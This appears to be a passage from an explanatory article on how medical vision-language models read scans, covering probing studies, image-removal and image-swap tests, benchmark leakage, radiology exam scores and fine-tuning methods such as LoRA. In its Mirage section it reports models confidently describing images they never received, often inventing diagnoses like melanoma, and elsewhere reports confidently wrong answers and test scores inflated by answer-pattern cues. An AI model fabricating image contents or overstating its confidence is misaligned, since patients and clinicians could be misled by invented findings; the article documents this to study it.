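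MedGemma's errors on skin photographs show how scarce images could produce a recognition gap. According to *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, the 4-billion-parameter version labelled nearly all cases of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as basal cell carcinoma, even though it could describe lupus in detail when asked in text. Adding a short description of each disease's appearance to the answer options raised accuracy on one set of photographs from 17% to 24%. Attaching the descriptions to the wrong diseases lowered it to 13%, so their content mattered, not just the longer prompt. Too few lupus photographs in the training data would explain these results, but outsiders can't check because Google hasn't published the data's exact composition.

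### Scans with depth

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, and a finding may be visible on only a few of them. Public data contain few complete stacks, called volumes. Tang and colleagues describe AbdomenAtlas as one of the largest public datasets, and it has 1.5 million two-dimensional CT images but only 5,195 volumes. Another dataset, CT-RATE, has 25,692 chest scans. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* notes that datasets collected from the internet usually lack full volumes. A journal figure typically shows only the slice that illustrates the finding.

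The size of scans is also a problem. At Gemma 3's 256 tokens per image, a CT scan of 300 slices would use 76,800 of the 128,000 tokens the model accepts. Whoever prepares the input may send only a few slices and leave out the one that matters. The dataset counts show that models get little training on volumes, but they don't show how much this lowers accuracy.

### How a probe locates a gap

Poor training data can leave its mark in the vision encoder or in the language model, and probes can help to tell which.

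Suppose a researcher has 1,000 chest X-rays, half with a collapsed lung. The researcher runs each one through the model without changing its weights and records the numbers at one chosen layer. At that layer every image patch has its own vector, so the researcher either averages them or takes the vector at the last position in the input, from which the model computes the first word of its answer. The result is one vector, h, for each X-ray. On 800 of the X-rays, the researcher then trains a small classifier, often a logistic regression:

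p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Here p is the estimated probability of a collapsed lung, and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant c. If the classifier does well on the other 200 X-rays, the vectors at that layer contain information that separates the two groups. Repeating this at every layer shows where the information appears and where it fades. All X-rays of one patient have to be on the same side of the split, because otherwise the classifier could do well by using features specific to that patient instead of signs of a collapsed lung.

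A logistic regression can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it could miss information stored in a more complicated form. It was enough on the three sets of medical image questions that *MedProb* (2026) tested, where a more flexible probe raised average accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and lowered it from 81.3% to 80.9% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision.

### Fourteen medical models, layer by layer

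Zhu and colleagues placed probes at every layer of 14 medical models from six families, including MedGemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision. They used 780 breast ultrasound images (normal, benign or malignant), 746 CT images (COVID-19 or not) and 5,856 chest X-rays of young children (pneumonia or normal). They probed each model as released and again after fine-tuning it on the dataset being tested.

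Even after this fine-tuning, the models' answers were on average only 86% correct on the ultrasound images, 81% on the CT images and 76% on the X-rays. The researchers also compared them with 23 conventional image classifiers, which output a category instead of text. The medical models struggled to match even the average of these much smaller programs. From the probe results, Zhu and colleagues derived four kinds of failure:

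- The encoder doesn't capture the details that separate the diagnoses.
- The connector loses detail when it converts the encoder's output.
- The language model doesn't extract the medical meaning of the image vectors.
- The model has the information at its last layer but generates the wrong answer.

Probe accuracy hardly changed at the connector, so the connector is unlikely to be the source of the gap. Results for the encoder and the language model varied much more from one model to another. Zhu and colleagues attribute the language model's problems to the order of its input. The image comes before the question, and each vector can draw only on what precedes it, so the image vectors can't adapt to the question. This explanation is plausible, but their probes don't test it. The written answer was occasionally more accurate than the probe at the last layer, so the step between them doesn't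 always reduce accuracy.

Their most informative experiment took the encoder out of the model. They trained the encoders of two models directly as classifiers, with the correct category as the only target:

| Accuracy on children's chest X-rays | MedGemma 1.5 4B | ShizhenGPT-7B-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, fine-tuned | 70% | 74% |
| Probe on the encoder's output | 70% | 75% |
| Encoder trained alone as a classifier | 85% | 88% |

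The images contained enough information and the encoder could extract it, but the usual training, which rewards a model for producing the right text, hadn't made it do so. The encoder trained alone also did best on the ultrasound images, scoring 3 to 4 points higher than the whole model. On the CT images, it did best for MedGemma 1.5 but only tied with the whole model for ShizhenGPT.

In skin photographs, by contrast, much of the loss comes after the encoder. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* compared MedGemma with its encoder, MedSigLIP. Because MedSigLIP learned to match images with text, it can classify a photograph without additional training by choosing the disease name whose vector is closest to the image's. It beat the full MedGemma by 10 points on average over four datasets. Both scored low on a set of neglected tropical skin diseases, but MedSigLIP got 27% right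 and MedGemma 13%.

Where the gap appears therefore depends on the kind of image. The encoder's output was already poor for children's pneumonia. It was better for skin diseases, but the rest of the model didn't use it well. Zhu and colleagues used small datasets with broad categories, so their results don't show what happens with a single, specific finding.

### None of 432 collapsed lungs

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested seven findings one at a time by asking yes/no questions about X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a public dataset of 112,120 images. The study drew 72 X-rays for each combination of finding, sex, age group and correct answer, which gave 6,048 questions. Each finding was present in 432 X-rays and absent in another 432.

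The prompt asked whether there was evidence of the finding and required an answer starting with "Yes" or "No", followed by a brief explanation. All five models were small and downloadable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general-purpose model, while Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B are medical models made from it. MedGemma-4B has a different base. The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to almost everything, so Kale and Bajwa left it out of the finding-by-finding comparison. The table gives each model's recall in percent.

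| Finding | Qwen2.5-VL | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Lingshu | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0 | 0 | 67 | 38 |
| Fluid around the lung (effusion) | 0 | <1 | 70 | 79 |
| Poorly inflated lung tissue (atelectasis) | 2 | 48 | 63 | 95 |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 29 | 12 | 51 | 74 |
| Hazy patches (infiltration) | 40 | 64 | 59 | 60 |
| Larger round shadow (mass) | 3 | <1 | 62 | 46 |
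| Small round shadow (nodule) | 1 | <1 | 54 | 43 |

Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision answered "no" to all 864 questions about a collapsed lung. MedGemma reported poorly inflated tissue in 95% of the X-rays that showed it, but this high recall is misleading because the model also reported it in 68% of those that didn't. Lingshu was the only model with a balanced accuracy above 59% on all seven findings.

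Kale and Bajwa checked several innocent explanations for the zeros:

- The prompt might discourage "yes". They tried four versions, and Qwen2.5-VL still never said yes in 1,728 attempts. When forced to give a one-word answer, HuatuoGPT-Vision said yes for 79% of nodules but only 6% of collapsed lungs. Its false alarms for nodules rose about as much, so it hadn't become better at finding them.
- Shrinking the X-rays to 512 by 512 pixels might erase the thin line at the lung's edge. Qwen2.5-VL found none of 100 collapsed lungs at that size and none at 1,024 by 1,024.
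- Other diseases on the same X-ray might confuse the models. Among 210 X-rays where a collapsed lung was the only labelled finding, the two models still found none, while Lingshu found 60%.
- The models might be too small. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ten times the size, found 19 of 432. A larger MedGemma did improve, from 38% to 57%.

The labels in ChestX-ray14 are another possible problem, because software extracted them from radiology reports. Some X-rays labeled as collapsed lungs show a lung that had already re-expanded after treatment, with the drain still in place. So Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, a dataset in which radiologists outlined each collapse. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision again found none of the 432 collapses, including the 144 largest. Lingshu found 86%, with false alarms on 25% of the X-rays without a collapse, and MedGemma found 47%, with false alarms on 5%.

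Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision have the same base, so their difference must come from the additional training, and the images may explain it. *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale* (2024) reports that the model's developers collected images from PubMed and kept about 915,000. Lingshu's training also included PubMed figures, but Zhu and colleagues list several hospital collections of chest X-rays as well, including MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus. This fits the idea that journal figures are a poor substitute for hospital scans.

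The comparison isn't controlled, though. Lingshu's developers used far more data, about 5 million samples according to *Lingshu* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2025), and wrote new captions because they thought existing ones lacked detail. They also trained the vision encoder, which HuatuoGPT-Vision's recipe leaves unchanged, according to Zhu and colleagues. Any of these differences could explain the result. The two models do show that the base model's design didn't prevent it from learning to detect a collapsed lung, and that medical fine-tuning alone didn't guarantee that it would.

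### Is the knowledge absent?

The two failing models could already produce the textbook fact. For an X-ray that showed a collapsed lung, Qwen2.5-VL generated an explanation that described the sign of one, a clear space between the lung and the chest wall, but concluded that the image had no such space. A textbook page would have added little to what the model could already generate.

Whether the models had the visual information is harder to say. Kale and Bajwa trained logistic-regression probes on the last layer of each model's language part, at the position where it begins its answer:

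| AUC for a collapsed lung | Qwen2.5-VL | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Lingshu | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ChestX-ray14, no visible drain | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| SIIM-ACR | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

On the X-rays that radiologists had outlined, the probe could partly separate collapsed from healthy lungs using the internal activations of models that never answered "yes". Kale and Bajwa conclude that these models represent the finding but suppress it at the output. On ChestX-ray14, the information in Qwen2.5-VL was easiest to recover at the first layer of the language model and became harder to recover after that, whereas in Lingshu it was easiest to recover near the end.

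Kale and Bajwa acknowledge that suppression is only part of the explanation, because the information is also weaker in the failing models. On X-rays with a collapsed lung, Qwen2.5-VL gave "yes" an average probability of just 2.6% relative to "no". Ranking the ChestX-ray14 images by how far each model leaned towards "yes" gives an AUC of only 0.59 for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.84 for Lingshu. So lowering Qwen2.5-VL's threshold for a "yes" to, say, 2% would find some collapsed lungs but raise almost as many false alarms.

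It is therefore too simple to say that the knowledge is either absent or fully present but unexpressed. A successful probe leaves three questions unresolved.

First, the probe is a classifier trained on hundreds of labelled X-rays. It can find a pattern in the model's internal values even if the model never learned to link that pattern to the words "collapsed lung".

Second, the probe may rely on something that often appears alongside the finding. Many ChestX-ray14 patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain. When Kale and Bajwa kept only the positive X-rays with no visible drain, AUC fell for every model and dropped below chance for the two failing models. That subset has only 92 positive X-rays, and a model rather than a radiologist judged whether a drain was visible. Kale and Bajwa consider SIIM-ACR the decisive test because its outlines mark the collapse itself. But a patient can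 have both a collapsed lung and a drain, so the outlines don't fully rule out that the probe detected drains there too.

Third, the model may not use the information. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which probed Qwen2.5-VL on images of construction hazards, makes this distinction and separately tests whether the model uses the information, by intervening and checking whether the output changes. Kale and Bajwa intervened on the images by replacing each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. They also made separate, harmless edits, such as a slight rotation. Across all findings, Lingshu's answers changed 46 percentage points more often after the swap than after the harmless edits. For Qwen2.5-VL the difference was 7.5 points, so its answers hardly depended on what the X-ray showed.

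A researcher could intervene more directly by strengthening the pattern that the probe found inside Qwen2.5-VL and checking whether the model starts to answer "yes" for the right patients. If it did, a fix at the output might recover some of the missed cases without retraining the model to read X-rays. Kale and Bajwa did not run this experiment.

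## How large the gap is now, and what test scores can show

The models that missed all 432 collapsed lungs were small ones that anyone can download. Frontier models do much better with images, and on one hard radiology test the best of them now almost match radiologists' accuracy. It is less clear how well such scores measure the ability to read scans, because models can answer many medical image questions correctly without the image.

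### Frontier models against radiologists

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), an image test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, uses complex cases of the kind that radiologists struggle with. On the first version, board-certified radiologists got 83% of the diagnoses right and trainees got 45%. The best model of September 2025 got about 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51%, which made it the first general-purpose model to beat the trainees.

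The second version, from summer 2026, also tests whether a model lowers its confidence or declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring. Each of 16 models diagnosed 200 cases, rated its confidence from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know". A correct answer with full confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one with full confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets half of them right scores 0. One that gets 80 right with full confidence and answers "I don't know" to the other 120 scores 800.

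The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy, so its lower score must have come mostly from confident wrong answers. Downloadable models and medical models did much worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

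GPT-6 and Gemini 4 came out after these results, so the current gap may be smaller. The cases are also deliberately hard and test models at the edge of what specialists can diagnose, where a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as poor recognition. The results don't measure the error rate on the ordinary X-rays that make up most of a radiologist's day.

Other comparisons with doctors favour the models more. The summary *GPT-5 tops multimodal medical QA* (2025) reports that in August 2025, researchers at Emory University found that GPT-5 beat doctors who were not yet licensed on the hardest image test they used. A month later, GPT-5 and other models scored below radiology trainees on RadLE. Whether a model does better than doctors can therefore depend on which doctors took part and which questions they answered.

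### Text questions and image questions

Frontier models answer nearly all ordinary text-only exam questions correctly. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of US licensing exam questions correctly, ahead of two products built for clinicians.

Models still do poorly on harder text questions. Warner and colleagues ran 61 models on Medmarks, their text-only suite, and published the results in May 2026. The newest closed frontier models they tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 78% on MedQA but only 24% on the text part of MedXpertQA. The 24% average includes some tiny models, but even the large downloadable ones reached only about 29%. Rankings also changed with the question format. Gemini 3 Pro came first on questions with a checkable answer but eighth of twelve on open-ended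 ones, where GPT-5.2 came first.

Images don't explain the whole difference between a MedQA score of 97% and a RadLE score of 51%, because the RadLE cases are also much harder. A fairer comparison takes questions with and without images from the same exam. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) did this in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, using Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave 839 questions, some with images, to GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models under various settings. The best configuration got 94.8% right.

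The models did worse on questions with images, though receiving the image helped a good deal. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about a third of the odds on other questions when the model received the image, and about a ninth when it didn't. For a model that gets 95% of the text questions right, this would mean roughly 86% on image questions with the image and 68% without. The two sets of questions may also differ in other ways, since examiners may attach images to harder topics.

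García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón also compared which questions were hard for the models and which were hard for human candidates. If the models were like very strong human candidates, they should do worst on the questions that people find hardest. A simulation based on that assumption predicted a correlation of 0.63 between human and model results across questions, but the actual correlation was 0.40. A human candidate who scores 95% has probably also mastered the easier material that the exam didn't cover, but the weaker correlation makes that inference less safe for a model.

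### Taking the image away

The simplest way to test whether a score depends on the images is to remove them. Gu and colleagues did this with six models from 2024 and 2025 on the NEJM and JAMA questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
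| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

GPT-5 lost less than 4 points on the JAMA cases without the images, so its 87% there mainly measures how well it reads case descriptions. This isn't necessarily a weakness, because a good doctor could also make the diagnosis without the image if the description points to only one.

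Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. The text of such a question may be only "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these questions right with the image and 37.7% without it. Random guessing would average 20%, and on 175 questions chance would rarely move the score more than 6 points from that average.

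Including the image raised GPT-5's accuracy on these questions by almost 29 points, so the model does use images. But its accuracy was 66% on questions that need the image, compared with 81% on the full test. The full-test score therefore overstates by about 15 points how well GPT-5 interprets medical images.

In similar tests in other countries, models scored 3 to 28 percentage points lower without the images. On Japan's radiology board exam, OpenAI's o3 scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with the images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian exam questions with a blank placeholder. Accuracy fell from 84% to 81% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 83% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 88% to 80% for GPT-5-mini,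 and from 83% to 55% for GPT-4o.

Felizzi and colleagues call GPT-4o's large drop the strongest evidence of real dependence on the image. They also report that the drop came largely from refusals, which count as wrong answers. Frequent refusals also explain why GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below chance, on the 175 NEJM questions without the image. A large drop may only mean that a model doesn't guess when the image is missing, which is desirable but tells us little about how well it reads images.

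The Italian questions also show how hard it is to judge whether a question needs its image. The researchers chose all 60 because they required an image, but GPT-4o answered one correctly without its photographs. The question described a 73-year-old man with several rough, brown, clearly bordered growths on his trunk, and the model correctly diagnosed a common, harmless skin growth.

### Shuffled options, odd distractors and swapped images

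Gu and colleagues changed the 175 questions in several ways to find out how a model can score 38% when they give it almost no useful information.

Gu and colleagues first shuffled the answer options. Without images, every model's score fell, with GPT-5 dropping from 37.7% to 32.0%. They take this as a sign that models rely partly on the position of an answer. With images, GPT-5 rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, which they think was probably due to chance. But GPT-5's fall amounts to ten questions and its rise to eight, so it is hard to attribute only the rise to chance. The fall across all models is better evidence of an effect. Warner and colleagues also found that the order of the options affected answers in their text-only tests, mostly for smaller models and Grok 4.

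Replacing the distractors (the wrong options) had a much larger effect. Gu and colleagues swapped them one by one for options from unrelated questions. When all four were irrelevant, GPT-5's accuracy with the image rose to 90.9%, as expected, since a model looking at a rash can easily rule out a broken bone. Its accuracy without the image fell to 20%, the same as random guessing.

The original distractors must therefore have been helping the model to guess. The model may have memorized some of the questions during training. If hundreds of questions share the wording "What is the diagnosis?", the set of five options identifies a particular question, and a model trained on that question might recall the answer that goes with the set. The distractors could also help without any memorization, because people who write exam questions choose distractors that resemble the right answer, so the right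 answer is often the option that has most in common with the rest. Unrelated distractors would remove both clues, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In another variant, the researchers replaced one distractor with "Unknown". GPT-5 could have chosen it to signal that it lacked information, but its accuracy rose by about 5 points. Ruling out one of five options raises the expected accuracy of random guessing from 20% to 25%, so the gain is about what one would expect if the model discarded "Unknown". The prompts told models to give only the index and content of an option, which discouraged them from saying that the image was missing.

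For the last change, Gu and colleagues kept the text of 40 questions but replaced each image with one that matched one of the distractors, so that this option became the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

Gu and colleagues conclude that models rely on learned links between particular pictures and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret. GPT-5 still chose the answer that matched the new picture about half the time, far more often than chance. Errors that kept the old answer would suggest memory or reliance on the text, but other errors could just mean that the new picture was difficult.

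### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) extended the image-removal test to newer models. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and others questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions like those testers commonly use, the figure rose to 90–100% for most models.

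In medicine, these invented images tend to show disease. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times to diagnose each of several kinds of missing image, it sometimes called the image normal or gave no diagnosis, but it more often named a disease. Common diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma. If a patient's skin photograph failed to upload, the model could tell them that it shows cancer.

The researchers then calculated what they call a mirage score:

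mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

By this measure, GPT-5's score on Gu and colleagues' 175 questions would be 37.7 / 66.3, or 57%. Asadi and colleagues calculated the same measure for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six image tests, including VQA-RAD and the image part of MedXpertQA. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and more on the medical tests than on the general ones.

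These percentages overstate the problem because the formula doesn't subtract lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 65% of a set of yes/no questions right with the images and 50% without. Its mirage score is 77%, even though it is only guessing without the images. VQA-RAD has many yes/no questions, so guessing could account for part of its high score.

In one experiment, researchers took Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, a small language model that can't process images, and fine-tuned it on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On ReXVQA's held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing X-rays it had never seen, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

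The small model couldn't receive X-rays, so the wording and structure of ReXVQA's questions must give away many of the answers. It learned these patterns by training on thousands of questions from the same source, so its result doesn't show that frontier models get their ReXVQA scores in the same way. But a medical model fine-tuned on ReXVQA's training questions could improve greatly on the test without getting any better at reading X-rays.

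Test questions that models can answer without the image are hard to remove. A common method is to tell a model that there is no image, ask it to guess, and discard the questions it gets right. But GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when told to guess than when asked the same questions as if the image were there, so this method would miss some of the questions that should be removed.

### Questions that leaked into training data

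Clues in a question would help even a model that had never seen the test. Leakage is a different problem, in which the test questions and answers were in the training data. Gu and colleagues point out that many of their questions are public on the internet, so a developer could collect them by accident. *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists possible leakage as one of the weaknesses of public image tests.

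Direct evidence that models have seen the test questions is scarce because outsiders can't inspect the training data. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming a test in the prompt made models significantly more accurate on it. They suspect that the models had learned the test's typical patterns from its training questions and from leaked test questions. The name could also help a model match the style of answer the graders want.

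The best protection against a model having seen the questions is a test newer than the model. The Spanish exams took place in January 2026, after the release of GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models, so those models can't have been trained on them. They still reached 94.8%. Obvious surface clues can't explain this either, since always choosing the longest option would have scored only 34.6%. High scores on text exams therefore reflect knowledge of medicine, or at least of what medical exams cover. High scores on image questions are weaker evidence, because the models also did fairly well without the images.

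### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Removing the image is unnatural, so a model's behaviour without it may not show what the model does with a real X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used a better method: they kept the question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's, as Kale and Bajwa did.

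Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight downloadable models on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. For the questions each model had answered correctly, they replaced the original X-ray with one from a different patient. If a model had correctly reported a collapsed lung, its answer should stay the same when the new patient also has one and change when the new patient's lungs are normal. The researchers measured the percentage of answers that stayed the same when they should have and the percentage that changed when they should have. They also calculated balanced accuracy on the questions that need the image.

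| System | Answer kept, same finding | Answer changed, opposite finding | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 57.4 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 100 | 0 | 53.0 |

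The eighth system, DeepSeek-R1-7B, also received only text and had the lowest balanced accuracy, 43.3%.

A model that answers at random would often change its answer when an X-ray is swapped for one with the opposite finding, but it would do so just as often when the new X-ray shows the same finding. The researchers therefore subtracted the second rate from the first. Mistral changed 15.0% of its answers when the finding changed and 13.6% when it didn't. That difference of 1.4 points is too small to distinguish from zero, so Mistral's answers didn't measurably depend on the finding. For Gemma 4 the difference was about 31 points. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, so its answers never changed.

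Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 clearly use the X-ray, but not reliably. When the X-ray was swapped for one showing the opposite finding, they kept about half of the answers that the swap had made wrong. The RAD-DINO classifier, which is essentially a probe on a vision encoder with no language model, did best by a small margin. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that medical models struggled to match much smaller image classifiers.

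Ordinary accuracy would have hidden most of this. Across all questions, the text-only MedGemma scored 55.3%, higher than Mistral (46.6%) and LLaVA-Med (47.9%), which both received the X-rays. On a subset in which every patient had the finding, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points above Gemma 4, by answering "yes" to nearly every question. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on that subset.

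Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the part of the image where radiologists had marked the finding, to see which correct answers depended on it. The models were no more confident in those answers than in their other correct answers.

Two radiologists also read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86% and 82%. The eight systems scored between 50% and 73%, so on simple yes/no questions the best downloadable models were still at least 9 points behind a specialist in 2026. The study didn't include closed frontier models, which may do better.

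### Are the tests at fault, or the models?

One reply to the image-removal studies is that they expose flaws in the tests more than in the models. A model told to choose one of five options can reasonably choose the likeliest. Doctors do the same when a scan is late, and it is good medicine to use the patient's history to narrow down the possibilities. If GPT-5 can solve 83% of the JAMA cases from the description alone, they are a poor test of image reading, and the result doesn't show how well GPT-5 reads images.

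This reply is largely right about the removal tests. They show how much of a score could have come from the text, but not whether it did when the image was there.

Flaws in a test don't explain why a model describes an X-ray that nobody sent, though. A model could say that there is no image, and some do. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, when there was no X-ray, Gemma 4 declined every question about whether a finding was present. When the researchers sent a photograph of a cat instead, it usually replied that it couldn't answer "because there is no chest". But Qwen3-VL kept answering without an image and reproduced 64% of its earlier correct answers.

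Failures on image-swap tests are also much harder to blame on the test. If a model gives the same answer for an X-ray of a collapsed lung and one of a healthy lung, the fault lies with the model, because the question is fair and both X-rays are real and contain the information needed to answer it.

Another complaint, which has some force, is that these studies test outdated models. The best RadLE score rose from about 30% to 51% in two months, so a paper that takes a year to appear can understate what current models can do. The same is true of downloadable models. Qwen3-VL-32B used the X-rays in Lotfinia and colleagues' study, while the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly did so in Kale and Bajwa's. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did modestly better, even under their stricter conditions.

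The exact accuracies from 2025 shouldn't be used as estimates for GPT-6 or Gemini 4, but the findings about the tests don't go out of date in the same way. If GPT-5 can answer a question from its wording, a stronger model will be able to as well, and probably more models will. Better text reasoning therefore makes a flawed image test less informative. Asadi and colleagues also report that, in some cases, the newest version of a model was more likely than older versions to describe images it had not been given.

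Recent evidence from outside medicine also suggests that image perception remains a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind on 24 November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Of all the wrong answers, 73% were in visual perception. Extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text, and often didn't fix the errors.

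## Fine-tuning on medical data and the gains developers report

Fine-tuning is the most direct way to improve a model that reads scans badly. Developers usually do it in stages that change different parts of the model, so different stages can close different gaps.

### How Google made MedGemma from Gemma 3

Google Research and Google DeepMind first retrained Gemma 3's vision encoder on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text. The encoder learns to score an image as a match with its own text and a mismatch with other text. To match a chest X-ray with a report that mentions a collapsed lung, the encoder has to keep the details that distinguish that lung from a healthy one. This stage of training can therefore correct an encoder that misses such details.

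About 32.6 million of the 33 million training pairs are small patches cut from microscope slides, so the training was narrower than the total suggests. All other image types together make up about 635,000 pairs, including 231,483 chest X-rays and 199,258 retinal photographs.

In the second stage, the developers trained the language model to use the new encoder's output. They continued Gemma 3's original training and gave medical images with text a weight of 10% in the mix. For each token of the text that goes with an image, training lowers this quantity:

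loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

If a report contains the word "pneumothorax" and the model gave it a probability of 2%, the loss for that word is about 3.9. At 90%, the loss is about 0.1. Lowering the loss over many reports teaches the model to link patterns in the image vectors to medical words, which a model with a recognition gap needs to learn. The developers added no text-only medical data at this stage because Gemma 3's original text data were already large and general.

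The third stage, post-training, consists of distillation and reinforcement learning. In distillation, a larger "teacher" model answers medical questions, and the smaller model learns to reproduce the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible tokens. Google used about 200,000 text-only questions from collections such as MedQA and another 200,000 written by the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the model answers questions about medical images, software scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developers chose reinforcement learning for images because it generalized better than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy reference answers.

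Distillation can pass on facts and ways of reasoning from a teacher model. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model sometimes produces, so it is probably better at strengthening an existing skill than at adding knowledge of an unfamiliar disease.

Most of the data in the first two stages was general. Medical pairs had a weight of 2% in the encoder's training, and SigLIP's original data made up the rest. The developers wanted to keep the model's existing skills, which training on medical data alone can erode. General data can also help with medical questions. When Xu and colleagues left 1.2 million general image samples out of the last training stage of Lingshu, its score on the medical part of MMMU, a set of college-level image questions, fell from 54.0% to 51.4%. The base model scored 50.6%. The researchers suggest that general data teach the model to read charts and other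 complex formats that are scarce in medical image collections.

### Training less than 1% of the numbers

Updating all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models. A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

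W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8. Training adjusts only A and B, which together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W has.

A reduces the 4,096 numbers that enter the layer to 8, B expands those 8 back to 4,096, and the layer adds the result to its usual output. The change to the layer's output is therefore a mixture of 8 fixed patterns. After training, the developers can add BA to W permanently, so the model runs no slower than before. In the text-only tests in *LoRA*, this method matched or beat full fine-tuning.

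In *PeFoMed*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to adapt the general-purpose model MiniGPT-v2 to medicine. They trained the connector and the LoRA matrices in the language model, first on captioned medical images and then on medical questions and X-ray reports, but left the vision encoder unchanged. Although this training can teach the language model to make better use of what the encoder captures, it can't help the encoder capture a thin line that it misses. That limit comes from leaving out the encoder rather than from LoRA, since *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that LoRA also works in vision models.

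### LLaVA-Med and Lingshu

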